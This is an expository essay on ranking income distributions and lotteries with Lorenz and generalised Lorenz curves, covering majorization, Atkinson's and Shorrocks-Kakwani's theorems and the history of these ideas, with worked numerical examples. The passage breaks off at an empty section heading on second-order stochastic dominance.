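# Ranking Risky Prospects and Unequal Distributions with Lorenz and Generalised Lorenz Curves

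## Distributions, lotteries and the curves that describe them

A Lorenz curve shows the share of total income received by any given fraction of the population, counted from the poorest person up. When everyone has the same income, the curve is a straight diagonal, and it falls further below that diagonal as incomes grow more unequal. The generalised Lorenz curve is the Lorenz curve multiplied by average income, so its height depends on both the level of income and how it is distributed. Economists rank income distributions by comparing these curves. Decision theorists rank lotteries in an equivalent way, usually under the name of second-order stochastic dominance, because a lottery's outcomes can be ordered from worst to best just as people can be ordered from poorest to richest.

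If one curve lies above another, everyone whose preferences meet a few broad conditions will rank the two distributions the same way, even if their preferences differ in other respects. However, this method leaves some pairs of distributions unranked.

Max Otto Lorenz, an American graduate student, published the curve in 1905. He drew it with the axes reversed from today's, and its name dates from a 1912 textbook by Wilford King, according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics. Two French writers, Chatelain and Séailles, proposed much the same diagram within a few years, and Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, treats the curve as a multiple discovery. Welfare economics provided a reason to prefer the higher of two curves. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, pointed to a passage in A. C. Pigou's *Wealth and Welfare* (1912)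 and stated what he called the principle of transfers, that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, provided the transfer is not too large.

### One list, two readings

The list A = (1, 6, 8, 13) can describe the incomes of four people, or a lottery ticket that pays 1, 6, 8 or 13, each with probability one quarter. In both cases each number has a quarter of the weight, and the average is 7. A theorem about weights on numbers holds whether the weights represent shares of the population or probabilities, so changing the terms turns a result from the theory of risk into a result about inequality.

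Anthony Atkinson made the most influential use of this in 1970, when he defined inequality aversion as equivalent to risk aversion. Aaberge (1993) explains in *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings* that Atkinson did so because the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle coincides with a principle about spreading out the outcomes of a lottery. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently proposed similar ideas in 1969, as Aaberge (2017) points out in a collective tribute to Atkinson.

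The double reading rests on two assumptions that are easy to accept for lotteries but more substantial for people. The first is that it does not matter who holds which income: (1, 6, 8, 13) and (13, 1, 8, 6) are the same distribution. For a lottery, this means only that the payoffs and their probabilities matter, not the coin or die that produces them. The second is that only the proportion of people at each income matters, so a population of eight with two people at each of the four incomes in A counts as the same distribution as A. Dalton defended this assumption explicitly, arguing that copying a population multiplies the welfare it has and the welfare it could have by the same factor.

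The same mathematics applies to risk and inequality, but a person's attitudes to the two can differ. She may dislike gambling with her own income and be indifferent to gaps between other people's incomes, or the reverse, without contradicting the formulas.

Three more lists will serve alongside A:

- B = (2, 6, 8, 12), with mean 7
- C = (3, 4, 7, 14), with mean 7
- D = (2, 7, 7, 16), with mean 8

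### Quantiles, shares and the Gini coefficient

Write F(x) for the fraction of the population with an income of x or less, or for the probability that the lottery pays x or less. The quantile function Q turns this around. For each rank p between 0 and 1, Q(p) is the smallest income x for which F(x) is at least p. For A, Q(p) is 1 over the first quarter of the ranks, 6 over the second, 8 over the third and 13 over the last. Everything else follows by adding up quantiles:

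mean: μ = ∫₀¹ Q(t) dt

generalised Lorenz curve: GL(p) = ∫₀ᵖ Q(t) dt

Lorenz curve: L(p) = (1/μ) ∫₀ᵖ Q(t) dt = GL(p)/μ

Incomes are never negative, and their mean is positive. For a list of n incomes in ascending order, the integrals become sums. After the first k people, GL equals their combined income divided by n, and L equals their combined income divided by total income. Straight lines join these points. The slope of GL at any rank is the income at that rank. Each person has at least as much as the one before, so both curves bend upwards.

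| | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 | p = 3/4 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cumulative sum** | | | | |
| A | 1 | 7 | 15 | 28 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 16 | 32 |
| **Generalised Lorenz curve** | | | | |
| A | 0.25 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 7 |
| B | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 7 |
| C | 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 7 |
| D | 0.50 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 8 |
| **Lorenz curve** | | | | |
| A | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0.536 | 1 |
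| B | 0.071 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 1 |
| C | 0.107 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| D | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.500 | 1 |

The poorer half of A, for instance, has 7 of the 28 units, a quarter of the total. One distribution Lorenz-dominates another when its Lorenz curve is nowhere below the other's, and the distribution with the higher curve is more equal. Generalised Lorenz dominance is the same relation between generalised curves. The two relations agree among A, B and C because dividing by a common mean cannot change which curve is higher. They can disagree when D is included. B has a higher Lorenz curve than D, but D's generalised curve is never below B's and is above it at two of the four points.

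The Lorenz curve depends only on income shares, so it does not change when every income doubles. Treating inequality as unchanged in that case is a judgement about what inequality is, and Dalton did not share it. He defined inequality as the welfare an equal division of total income would produce, divided by the welfare the actual division produces. If each person's welfare is the logarithm of income, this ratio is 1.21 for A and falls to 1.15 when all four incomes double, so by his definition proportionate growth makes a society more equal.

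The Gini coefficient condenses the Lorenz curve into one number, twice the area between the curve and the diagonal:

G = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ L(p) dp

The Gini coefficient G also equals the average gap between two incomes drawn at random, with replacement, divided by twice the mean. The six pairs in A differ by 5, 7, 12, 2, 7 and 5, a total of 38. Counting each pair in both orders gives 76, and dividing by the 16 possible draws gives an average gap of 4.75, so G = 4.75/14 = 0.339. The same calculation gives 0.286 for B, 0.321 for C and 0.328 for D.

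Corrado Gini's original formula differs slightly from the modern coefficient. In his 1914 paper, which Giorgi (2005) introduced to English readers in *Reasons for a translation*, Gini added up the gaps between population share and income share at every rank below the top, then divided by the sum of those population shares. This ratio reaches 1 when one person has everything. For the four people in A it is 0.452, noticeably larger than the modern coefficient of 0.339. Pellegrino traces the modern version to Gaetano Pietra, who in 1915 worked out the exact area under a Lorenz curve made of straight segments. Pietra's version can never exceed (n − 1)/n, or 0.75 for four people, but it has the advantage of staying the same when the population is copied. If each person in A is replaced by two identical people, Gini's ratio drops to 0.388, while the modern coefficient remains 0.339. The difference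 between the two measures vanishes in large populations. Gini's ratios for real data ranged from under 2 per cent for the heights of men at an Egyptian oasis, through 50 per cent for incomes in Saxony in 1910, to 93 per cent for Danish fortunes in 1909.

### Utility, transfers and spreads

To say that a higher curve is better, one needs some description of what people want. The usual one is a utility function u, which assigns a value to each income or outcome. It is increasing if more is always better. The square root is an example: it gives 4 a value of 2 and 16 a value of 4. A utility function is concave if the value of an average is never less than the average of the values. Formally, for any x and y and any weight w between 0 and 1,

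u(wx + (1 − w)y) ≥ w·u(x) + (1 − w)·u(y).

A function is concave if each extra unit of income adds no more to its value than the unit before it. The square root is again an example. The midpoint of 4 and 16 is 10, and its square root is about 3.16, which is more than 3, the average of the square roots of 4 and 16.

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of u over its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If u is the square root, an even chance of 4 or 16 has an expected utility of 3. A person with this utility function would be equally content with 9 for certain, and would prefer the lottery's mean, 10, for certain to the lottery itself. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person is someone whose u is concave. The social reading averages u over people instead. Dalton stated three conditions under which that average represents total welfare: the welfare of different people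 adds up, income yields welfare in the same way for everyone, and each further unit of income yields less welfare than the last. The second condition is strong because it excludes the possibility that some people need more income than others to live equally well.

A progressive transfer takes an amount from a better-off person and gives it to a worse-off one without lifting the recipient above the donor's old position. Starting from (4, 16), a transfer of 2 gives (6, 14) and raises average utility on the square-root scale from 3 to about 3.10. A transfer of 6 makes the two people equal. A transfer of 8 gives (12, 8), which is the same distribution as a transfer of 4 produces, but with the two people's positions swapped. A transfer of 12 swaps their original positions, and anything larger leaves a wider gap than the original, so it is not a progressive transfer.

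The corresponding operation on lotteries, a mean-preserving spread, works in the opposite direction. It moves probability towards the extremes while keeping the mean the same. For example, changing the lottery (6, 14) to (4, 16) leaves the mean at 10. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) define this step for discrete lotteries with four outcomes as a shift of probability from the two inner outcomes to the two outer ones, as in this example. The reverse step, with people in place of probabilities, is the progressive transfer of 2.

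A second definition, also in use, involves three outcomes. It moves probability from a middle outcome to a lower one and a higher one, as when a certain 10 becomes an even chance of 4 or 16. Rothschild and Stiglitz thought they had proved that chains of four-outcome spreads connect every pair of discrete lotteries that their theory ranks. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, recounts how later writers found a mistake in the proof, how two attempts to repair it failed, and how Deb and Seo showed in 2011 that the claim is false for four-outcome spreads but true for three-outcome ones. The three-outcome spread is more basic, since a chain of them can reproduce any four-outcome spread. For example, two three-outcome spreads turn an even chance of 6 or 14 into an even chance of 4 or 16. The first replaces the 6 with a gamble that pays 4 with probability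 5/6 and 16 with probability 1/6, which averages 6. The second replaces the 14 with a gamble that has the two probabilities exchanged, which averages 14.

### Why some comparisons end without a verdict

A ranking is complete if, for any two distributions, at least one is at least as good as the other. A partial ranking can leave some pairs unranked. Rothschild and Stiglitz require their partial ranking to be reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself), transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) and antisymmetric (if X and Y are each at least as good as the other, they are the same distribution). Generalised Lorenz dominance meets all three conditions. Plain Lorenz dominance is reflexive and transitive, but it is antisymmetric only among distributions with equal means, because distributions with different means, such as (1, 3) and (2, 6),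 can have the same Lorenz curve.

The four lists show how the curves can rank one distribution above another and how they can fail to. Moving one unit from the richest person in A to the poorest gives B. This progressive transfer raises the curve at every rank between the two people and lowers it nowhere, so B dominates A. D comes from B in two steps, a transfer of 1 from the person with 8 to the person with 6, then a gift of 4 to the richest. Neither step lowers the generalised curve anywhere, but the gift lowers the Lorenz curve because it shrinks everyone else's share of the total.

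Two transfers turn A into C: a progressive transfer of 2 units from the second-poorest person to the poorest, and a regressive transfer of 1 unit from the person with 8 to the person with 13. The progressive transfer puts C's curve above A's at the first quarter of the population. The curves meet at the half, and C's is lower at three quarters. C's curve also crosses B's.

People who all dislike inequality can disagree about such a pair, so more careful measurement would not settle the ranking. Someone who values income by its square root prefers C, which has an average value of 2.53 against 2.47 for A. Someone who counts each unit up to 8 fully and ignores anything above 8 also has a concave utility function, but prefers A, which has an average value of 5.75 against 5.5 for C. Any criterion that requires both people to agree must therefore leave A and C unranked.

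Early writers on inequality knew of the difficulty. Dalton warned that the principle of transfers applies only to some of the cases in which total income and the number of people are fixed. In the paper that Giorgi republished, Gini listed crossing curves among the drawbacks of the graphical method and proposed his ratio as the remedy. Any two distributions can be compared with an index, but different indices can give different results. C is more equal than A by the Gini coefficient (0.321 against 0.339), but both have a variance of 18.5.

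## Comparing distributions with the same average

When two distributions have the same mean, the one with the higher Lorenz curve is also better in three other senses, each of which could have served as the definition of "more equal". Take two lists of n incomes, x and y, each in ascending order and with the same total. The following statements are either all true or all false:

1. The Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below that of y.
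2. A finite chain of progressive transfers leads from y to x.
3. Every income in x is a weighted average of the incomes in y, and the weights form a doubly stochastic matrix, a square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1.
4. For every concave function u, the sum of u over the incomes in x is at least as large as the sum over the incomes in y.

Statement 1 takes n − 1 comparisons of partial sums. Statement 4 concerns infinitely many utility functions, which nobody could check one by one.

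The mathematics is older than its use in economics. Robert Muirhead used chains of transfers between whole numbers in 1903 to prove an algebraic inequality. G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya developed the general theory in works of 1929 and 1934. According to Mosler's survey, *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, their results reached the economic literature only in the late 1960s.

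### Why each statement implies the next

**From the curve to the transfers.** Suppose the curve of x is nowhere below that of y and the lists differ. Say that a person in y has a surplus if her income exceeds the income at the same rank in x, and a deficit if it falls short. The following procedure turns y into x:

1. Find the poorest person with a surplus.
2. Among the people poorer than her, find the richest one with a deficit.
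3. Transfer the smaller of the surplus and the deficit from the first person to the second.
4. Repeat until the lists match.

Someone always qualifies in step 2. The poorest person whose income differs between the lists must have a deficit, since otherwise y's curve would be above x's at that rank. The transfer is progressive because the donor's target income is at least as high as the recipient's, and it leaves the donor at or above target and the recipient at or below target.

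The procedure can continue because y's curve never rises above x's. Nobody poorer than the donor has a surplus, so at every rank from the recipient's up to the one just below the donor's, y's partial sum is below x's by at least the recipient's deficit. The transfer raises these sums by at most that amount. Each transfer brings at least one person to her target and the last brings two, so n − 1 transfers are always enough.

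Going from A = (1, 6, 8, 13) to B = (2, 6, 8, 12) takes one round, because only the richest person has a surplus, only the poorest has a deficit, and both equal 1. Going from A to complete equality takes two rounds, through (1, 7, 7, 13) to (7, 7, 7, 7). An attempt to go from A to C = (3, 4, 7, 14) stops at (3, 4, 8, 13) because the person with 8 still has a surplus, but the only deficit left belongs to the richest person.

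**From the transfers to the matrix.** A transfer of t from someone with income b to someone with a lower income a replaces both incomes with averages of the two. With w = t/(b − a),

a + t = (1 − w)a + wb

b − t = wa + (1 − w)b.

For the transfer that turns A into B, w is 1/12, and the complete set of weights is:

| Income in B | Weight on 1 | Weight on 6 | Weight on 8 | Weight on 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
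| 2 | 11/12 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 11/12 |

Each column shows where one of the old incomes goes. The richest person keeps 11/12 of her 13 units and passes 1/12 to the poorest, who passes back 1/12 of her single unit, so the net transfer is one unit. A chain of transfers corresponds to a product of such matrices, and a product of doubly stochastic matrices is doubly stochastic.

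**From the matrix to the utilities.** Let tᵢⱼ be the weight that person i's new income places on the old income yⱼ. Each row of weights adds up to 1, so concavity gives

u(xᵢ) = u(Σⱼ tᵢⱼyⱼ) ≥ Σⱼ tᵢⱼu(yⱼ).

Adding these inequalities over all i gives statement 4. Each column also adds up to 1, so each u(yⱼ) has a total weight of 1 on the right, and the right-hand side becomes Σⱼ u(yⱼ).

**From the utilities back to the curve.** The function u(z) = min(z, c), which counts income only up to a cap c, is concave. To compare the poorest k people, set c equal to the kth lowest income in y. The other n − k people in y then each count for exactly c, so the capped sum for y is the combined income of its k poorest people plus (n − k)c. The capped sum for x is at most the combined income of *its* k poorest people plus (n − k)c, because capping never raises an income and leaves none above c. So if the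 capped sum for x is at least as large as the one for y, the k poorest people in x have at least as much combined income as the k poorest in y. Repeating this for every k gives statement 1.

For the poorest three people in A, the cap is 8. The capped sums are 23 for A and 24 for B, and subtracting 8 from each gives the partial sums, 15 and 16. The person in the previous section who ignored income above 8 illustrates a general result. Whenever two curves with the same mean cross, there is an inequality-averse person with a capped function who prefers the first distribution and another who prefers the second.

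For A and B, the reason for the agreement is clear without the general proof. The poorest person gains u(2) − u(1) and the richest loses u(13) − u(12), and if u is concave, the gain is at least as large as the loss. The average square root rises from 2.47 to 2.54, and the sum of the squares, whose negative is also concave, falls from 270 to 248. The sum does not change for a function capped at 1, which is why statement 4 needs "at least as large". If u is strictly concave, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, every progressive transfer that changes the distribution raises the sum.

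The proof did not require u to be increasing. When the means are equal, adding that requirement would not change the result, because the capped functions are enough to determine the ranking, and they never decrease.

### The same table as a set of gambles

The rows of the weights table can also describe bets. Suppose someone holds lottery B and, whenever it pays 2, exchanges the 2 for a gamble that pays 1 with probability 11/12 and 13 with probability 1/12. This gamble is fair because its mean is 2. Whenever the lottery pays 12, she exchanges the 12 for the gamble in the last row, whose mean is 12. Each column of the table adds up to 1, so she ends up with 1, 6, 8 or 13, each with probability one quarter, which is lottery A.

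This is the form in which Rothschild and Stiglitz worked. They considered lotteries with outcomes between 0 and 1, including continuous ones, and proved that three definitions of "Y is riskier than X" coincide. The first is that Y has the same distribution as X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever value X takes. The second is that every person with a concave u likes X at least as much as Y. The third compares areas under the distribution functions. Up to every outcome c, the area for Y must be at least as large as the area for X, and over the whole range the two areas must be equal. This area test and the capped functions are two forms of one condition, because the expected value of a lottery capped at c is

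c − ∫₀ᶜ F(z) dz.

Up to 8, the area is 2.25 for A and 2 for B, so the capped averages are 5.75 and 6. The usual definition of second-order stochastic dominance compares these areas.

The equivalence still holds despite the mistake described in the previous section, because three-outcome spreads are enough to prove it. A four-outcome spread takes probability from two different inner outcomes, so it cannot start from a guaranteed payment, which has only one outcome.

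The theorem requires u to be concave, because otherwise some mean-preserving spread raises the average of u. For example, counting the people at or above a poverty line uses a u that is not concave. If the line is 8, moving one unit in B from the person with 8 to the person with 2 is a progressive transfer, but it halves the count. A dominating lottery never has a larger variance than the one it dominates, but a smaller variance does not imply dominance. B has a smaller variance than C (13 against 18.5), but someone who cares only about the first 3 units prefers C, because the average after capping each outcome at 3 is 3 in C and 2.75 in B.

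Cuff, Cover and colleagues (2012), in *A Lattice of Gambles*, restate the theorem for a gambler in a casino that offers only fair bets. She can exchange one non-negative distribution of money for another with the same mean exactly when the new Lorenz curve is nowhere above the old one. If the curve has fallen anywhere, no fair bets can take her back. They also show that two distributions with crossing curves always have a closest common superior and a closest common inferior. For A and C, the superior is (3, 4, 8, 13), whose curve follows the higher of the two at every rank, and the inferior is (1, 6, 7, 14), whose curve follows the lower. People who dislike inequality may disagree about how to rank A and C, but none of them will rank either above (3, 4, 8, 13) or below (1, 6, 7, 14).

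### The route into welfare economics

Economists were slow to make the connection. Hauser (2023), in *Welfare, state, and values*, finds that the normative approach to inequality was neglected for almost five decades after Pigou and Dalton. Le Breton credits Serge-Christophe Kolm with first bringing results of this kind into financial and welfare economics, in papers from 1967 and 1969. Kolm showed that, for a fixed total income, a higher Lorenz curve corresponds to higher social welfare, and his 1969 paper also contained several generalisations.

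Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, reached the same result through the theory of risk. He judged an income distribution by the average of u, and showed that every choice of u ranks two distributions with the same mean in the same order if and only if their Lorenz curves do not cross. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, identify the central step as a proof that dominance in areas under the distribution function, which writers on risk used, is equivalent to dominance in areas under the quantile function. When the means are equal, this second test compares Lorenz curves. Atkinson also showed that progressive transfers can turn the distribution with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve without changing anyone's rank. He learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own.

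### Welfare without adding up utilities

In Atkinson's theorem, social welfare is a sum (or average) with one term per person. Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973), in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*, showed that the result does not depend on this additive form, which a critic of utilitarianism might reject. Let W be a function that assigns a level of welfare to a whole list of incomes. If x and y have the same mean and the Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below that of y, then W(x) ≥ W(y) for every Schur-concave W, additive or not.

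The proof follows quickly from statement 2. A Schur-concave function does not depend on who holds which income and never falls after a progressive transfer, so it cannot fall after a chain of such transfers. Conversely, suppose every Schur-concave function ranks x at least as high as y. For every concave u, the sum of u over incomes is Schur-concave, so it also ranks x at least as high as y. Taking u to be the capped functions again shows that the curve for x lies nowhere below the curve for y. The result extends to populations of different sizes for functions that do not change when the population is copied.

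Between the additive functions and the full Schur-concave class lie functions that are symmetric and quasi-concave. Symmetric means that swapping two people's incomes changes nothing, and quasi-concave means that an average of two distributions is never worse than the worse of the two. B is such an average:

(2, 6, 8, 12) = 11/12 × (1, 6, 8, 13) + 1/12 × (13, 6, 8, 1).

The two lists on the right are equally good by symmetry, so B is at least as good as either. As Mosler explains, the additive, symmetric quasi-concave and Schur-concave classes all produce the same partial ranking.

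This removes one reason a non-utilitarian might have for rejecting the Lorenz criterion. She may judge a society by its lowest income alone, which is 1 in A and 2 in B, or hold that the value of raising one person's income depends on what others have, which no sum of separate terms can express. Someone who follows the leximin rule, which compares the worst-off first and moves up to the next person only if there is a tie, has no welfare function of the usual kind, but she also prefers B. Insisting on additivity would not let its defenders rank any more pairs of equal-mean distributions.

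Schwartz and Winship note in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* that, for populations of the same size and mean, accepting the Lorenz criterion is identical to accepting the principle of transfers. An opponent can still deny that principle, which conflicts with many people's judgements, or deny that it is irrelevant who has which income. If the person with 13 has earned her income, or needs it to pay for medical care, a theorem about unlabelled lists of incomes gives the opponent no reason to approve of the transfer.

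### What a concave function expresses

The theorem requires u to be concave but gives no reason to think it is. Dalton's reason was that each extra unit of income benefits a person less than the last. On that reading, moving a unit from the richest person in A to the poorest is good because the recipient benefits more from it than the donor did. If u is the square root of income, the recipient gains 0.41 and the donor loses 0.14. The gap between the two people is not itself a reason for the transfer, and there would be no case for it if benefit did not diminish.

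On the other reading, u is the valuation of an observer who ranks income distributions and minds inequality for its own sake. Corrado Gini objected in 1921 that Dalton was measuring the inequality of welfare, whereas the Italian methods measured the inequality of incomes and wealth. Aaberge and colleagues point out that Atkinson agreed with Gini about what to measure and with Dalton that a welfare judgement was needed. Atkinson's social welfare function took incomes directly as its inputs, and its curvature expressed the preferences of a social planner.

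In the 1997 edition of *On Economic Inequality*, Amartya Sen credited Atkinson's article with reviving "a basically utilitarian perspective", though he also called the move productive. *Inequality and economics* (2017), a memorial essay from the LIS income data centre, contrasts this view with Atkinson's 1983 statement that nothing in the formulation is inherently utilitarian.

A sharper objection is that Atkinson's index can rise when people become more equal in welfare. Bengt Hansson raised it in 1977 and Sen in 1978, and Magdalou (2018) takes it up again in *Income inequality measurement*. The index is based on how far the equally distributed equivalent, the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it, falls short of the mean. Suppose two people have incomes of 4 and 16, and welfare equals income. The equivalent income is then the mean, 10, and measured inequality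 is zero. Now suppose that each unit above 10 yields only half as much welfare. The richer person's welfare falls to 13, so the welfare gap shrinks from 12 to 9. Average welfare is now 8.5, which is also the new equivalent income, so measured inequality rises from 0 to 1.5.

The example is damaging if u measures how well people's lives go and the index is meant to measure how unequal those lives are. If u is the planner's valuation, the rise in the index is unsurprising, because a planner who cares less about income above 10 would give up more total income to have it shared equally. Atkinson's reply therefore works, but summing u across people now relies on the ethical claim that the value of a change in one person's income is independent of everyone else's. That claim needs its own defence. Mosler mentions one possible source, a person who imagines having an equal chance of occupying every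 position in society and whose concave u expresses aversion to that risk.

Magdalou disagrees, holding that inequality of welfare does matter. He reinterprets the generalised entropies, a familiar family of indices that average φ(xᵢ) − φ(μ) over all people for a convex function φ. He treats the slope of φ as the utility function. The transfer from A to B then lowers total φ by the area under the utility function between 12 and 13, minus the area between 1 and 2. That difference is positive whenever utility increases with income, whether or not the utility function is concave. After a suitable normalisation, a more concave utility function gives a lower index, as Hansson and Sen wanted.

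The preference for B over A holds for every concave u under either interpretation. The interpretation matters when the curves cross, as they do for A and C, because choosing between the distributions then requires a particular u. Evidence about how people's lives change with income could help to determine u if u describes benefit, but it would not settle the shape of u if u expresses a planner's concern for equality.

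Current work still conflates the two. Craig and Sher (2026), in *Tax Salience*, model taxation with utilities that can be compared between people and call their objective utilitarian, but they also say that the curvature of u "encodes the degree of inequality aversion". People in the model decide how much to earn by weighing consumption against effort, and u is then applied to the result. Making u more curved changes how much each person's gains count in the total, but not anyone's decisions, so we could not tell from behaviour in the model which reading is right.

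### When people trade afterwards

Both readings assume that a person's income determines her u in the same way before and after a redistribution. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, show how this assumption can fail when people spend their incomes in a market, because a redistribution changes demand and therefore prices.

Their example has three people with identical tastes and two goods. Someone who consumes a units of the first good and b of the second has

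s = [¾a(b + 24)]^(1/3),

and her utility is 100s up to s = 6 and 594 + s beyond it. Utility is strictly concave, and it climbs steeply for the poor and slowly for the rich. Two poor people each start with 8 units of the first good and 4 of the second, and a rich person starts with 80 and 40. When they trade, the goods exchange one for one. The poor sell all of their second good and consume 12 units of the first, while the rich person consumes 72 and 48. Utilities are about 600, 600 and 610.

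Now the rich person gives 0.1 and 0.05 units of the two goods to the first poor person, and 7.9 and 3.95 units to the second. Everyone holds the goods in a two-to-one ratio, so the income shares do not depend on prices. The shares change from 8.3, 8.3 and 83.3 per cent to 8.4, 16.6 and 75 per cent, and the Lorenz curve of income rises.

The poorest person nevertheless ends up worse off. At the original prices, the recipients would spend additional income only on the first good, while the rich person would cut her spending on both goods equally. This raises demand for the first good, and so its price. Foster and colleagues put the new price ratio at 7/6 and the utilities at about 593, 601 and 608. Those figures omit a small purchase of the second good by the second recipient. Including it gives a price ratio of about 1.14 and utilities of about 594, 601 and 609, which lead to the same conclusion.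 The first poor person now consumes 11.7 units instead of 12, because the grant was too small to cover the higher price. The lowest utility, the sum of the two lowest and the total have all fallen. Every welfare function that increases with each person's utility and is Schur-concave in utilities therefore ranks the original, less equal income distribution higher.

The theorem about lists is still true, but here it applies to the wrong list. Foster and colleagues identify several cases in which a higher Lorenz curve of income does guarantee higher welfare after trade:

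- Incomes become completely equal.
- There are only two people, and each initial allocation leads to a single equilibrium price ratio.
- Everyone buys some of each good and divides additional income between the goods in the same way, so that redistribution leaves prices unchanged.

They also offer a test that works when prices change. Everyone's consumption in both situations is valued at the prices people faced in the situation thought to be better. If the Lorenz curve of these expenditures is higher in that situation, welfare is higher too. The proof combines the matrix argument with the fact that people chose what they bought. Each person could have afforded a weighted average of the bundles in the other situation, so her own bundle must be at least as good as that average. Because utility is concave, her utility is therefore at least the same weighted average of the utilities from those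 bundles.

In the example, the three people's purchases, valued at the original prices, cost 12, 12 and 120 before the grants and about 11.7, 23.0 and 109.3 after them, so the curves cross. They also cross at the new prices. This test therefore does not give the false ranking that comparing incomes gives, but it cannot show that the original situation was better.

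## Comparing distributions with different averages

When two distributions have different totals, Lorenz curves cannot show which is better, because they show only shares of the total and not its size. Bellù and Liberati (2005) illustrate this in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, using five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If the richest person loses 2 units and nobody gains, everyone else's share grows and the Lorenz curve rises, so the change ranks as an improvement. If the middle person gains 2 units and nobody loses, the new curve crosses the old one, so the curves do not rank the two distributions.

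B = (2, 6, 8, 12) and D = (2, 7, 7, 16) raise the same difficulty. B has the higher Lorenz curve but a lower mean, 7 compared with 8 for D.

### The theorem of Shorrocks and Kakwani

Anthony Shorrocks (1983) and Nanak Kakwani (1984) showed that the generalised Lorenz curve settles such cases. For two distributions x and y, the following statements are equivalent:

1. The generalised Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below that of y.
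2. For every increasing concave function u, the average of u is at least as high in x as in y.

"Increasing" here includes functions that are flat in places. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, note that Shorrocks did not state the theorem explicitly, although it follows from a corollary and some remarks in his article. They also trace the version for populations of equal size to a 1949 result by Tomić. Kakwani and Shorrocks seem to have been the first to use the criterion for populations of different sizes. Copying a list changes neither its curve nor its average of u, so we can compare three people with four by repeating the first list four times and the second three times, which gives two lists of twelve.

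If x has a higher Lorenz curve than y and a mean at least as high, its generalised curve is higher too. The theorem can also rank distributions when one has the higher Lorenz curve and the other has the higher mean. B has a higher Lorenz curve than D but a lower mean, and D's generalised curve is nowhere below B's, so everyone with an increasing concave u finds D at least as good.

Two necessary conditions for dominance are easy to check. The curve ends at the mean, so a distribution cannot dominate one with a higher mean. It starts with the poorest person's income, so in populations of equal size a distribution cannot dominate one whose poorest person is better off. D has a higher mean than C = (3, 4, 7, 14), but C's poorest person is better off than D's, so the criterion does not rank them.

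### Building a utility function out of caps

The proof first reduces the infinitely many utility functions to the capped functions min(x, z), which count income only up to z. Let z₁ < z₂ < … < zₘ be all the incomes that occur in either list. Let sⱼ be the average slope of u between zⱼ and zⱼ₊₁, and set sₘ = 0. Then at each of these incomes

u(x) = constant + Σⱼ₌₂ᵐ (sⱼ₋₁ − sⱼ) · min(x, zⱼ).

We can check the formula by moving x from one listed income, zⱼ, up to the next. Only the terms with caps at zⱼ₊₁ or above grow, and their weights add up to sⱼ, the slope of u there. None of the weights is negative. For all but the last, this is because u is concave, so its slopes never rise. The last weight is the slope sₘ₋₁, which is not negative because u is increasing.

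The theorem needs u to be increasing because of that last weight. The highest cap does not bind on anyone, so its term contributes the mean. When the means were equal, this term was the same for both lists, so the sign of its weight did not matter and u did not have to be increasing.

For B and D, with the square root as u, the pieces are as follows:

| Cap | Weight in the square root | Capped average, B | Capped average, D |
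|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.063 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 5.50 | 5.75 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 0.025 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 16 | 0.134 | 7.00 | 8.00 |

D's capped average is never lower than B's, so B cannot score higher under any non-negative weights. The average square root is 2.676 for D and 2.539 for B. Almost all of this difference comes from the last row, which reflects D's higher mean. About 0.003 comes from the cap at 7, where D's more equal middle incomes raise its capped average.

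### From shortfalls to the curve

The second step connects the caps with the generalised Lorenz curve. Define the expected shortfall below z, S(z), as the average of max(z − X, 0), where X is a randomly chosen income or the outcome of the lottery. The average income capped at z is z − S(z), so a higher capped average means a smaller shortfall. For any rank p and any target z,

S(z) = ∫₀¹ max(z − Q(t), 0) dt ≥ ∫₀ᵖ (z − Q(t)) dt = pz − GL(p).

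The inequality holds because the first integral replaces negative gaps with zero and also covers the ranks above p. The two sides are equal when z = Q(p), since everyone below rank p then has at most z and everyone above it has at least z. It follows that

GL(p) = max over z of [pz − S(z)]

S(z) = max over p of [pz − GL(p)].

Mathematicians call two functions related in this way convex conjugates. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, prove the relation for general lotteries with a finite mean and call the generalised curve the absolute Lorenz curve. For D at p = 1/2, the targets 6, 7 and 8 give values of 2, 2.25 and 2. The largest, 2.25, is the height of D's curve at that point.

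If x's shortfall is no larger than y's at every z, then each expression in the first maximum is at least as large for x as for y, and so is the maximum. The second formula gives the converse in the same way. Therefore x's generalised Lorenz curve is nowhere below y's exactly when x's capped average is nowhere below y's, and the previous step extends this to all increasing concave functions.

The vocabulary can mislead readers from finance. Bank regulators use "Expected Shortfall" for the average loss in the worst fraction p of cases, as do Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*. If losses are negative incomes, this measure equals −GL(p)/p, so a higher generalised Lorenz curve means a smaller Expected Shortfall at every level.

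### Second-order stochastic dominance

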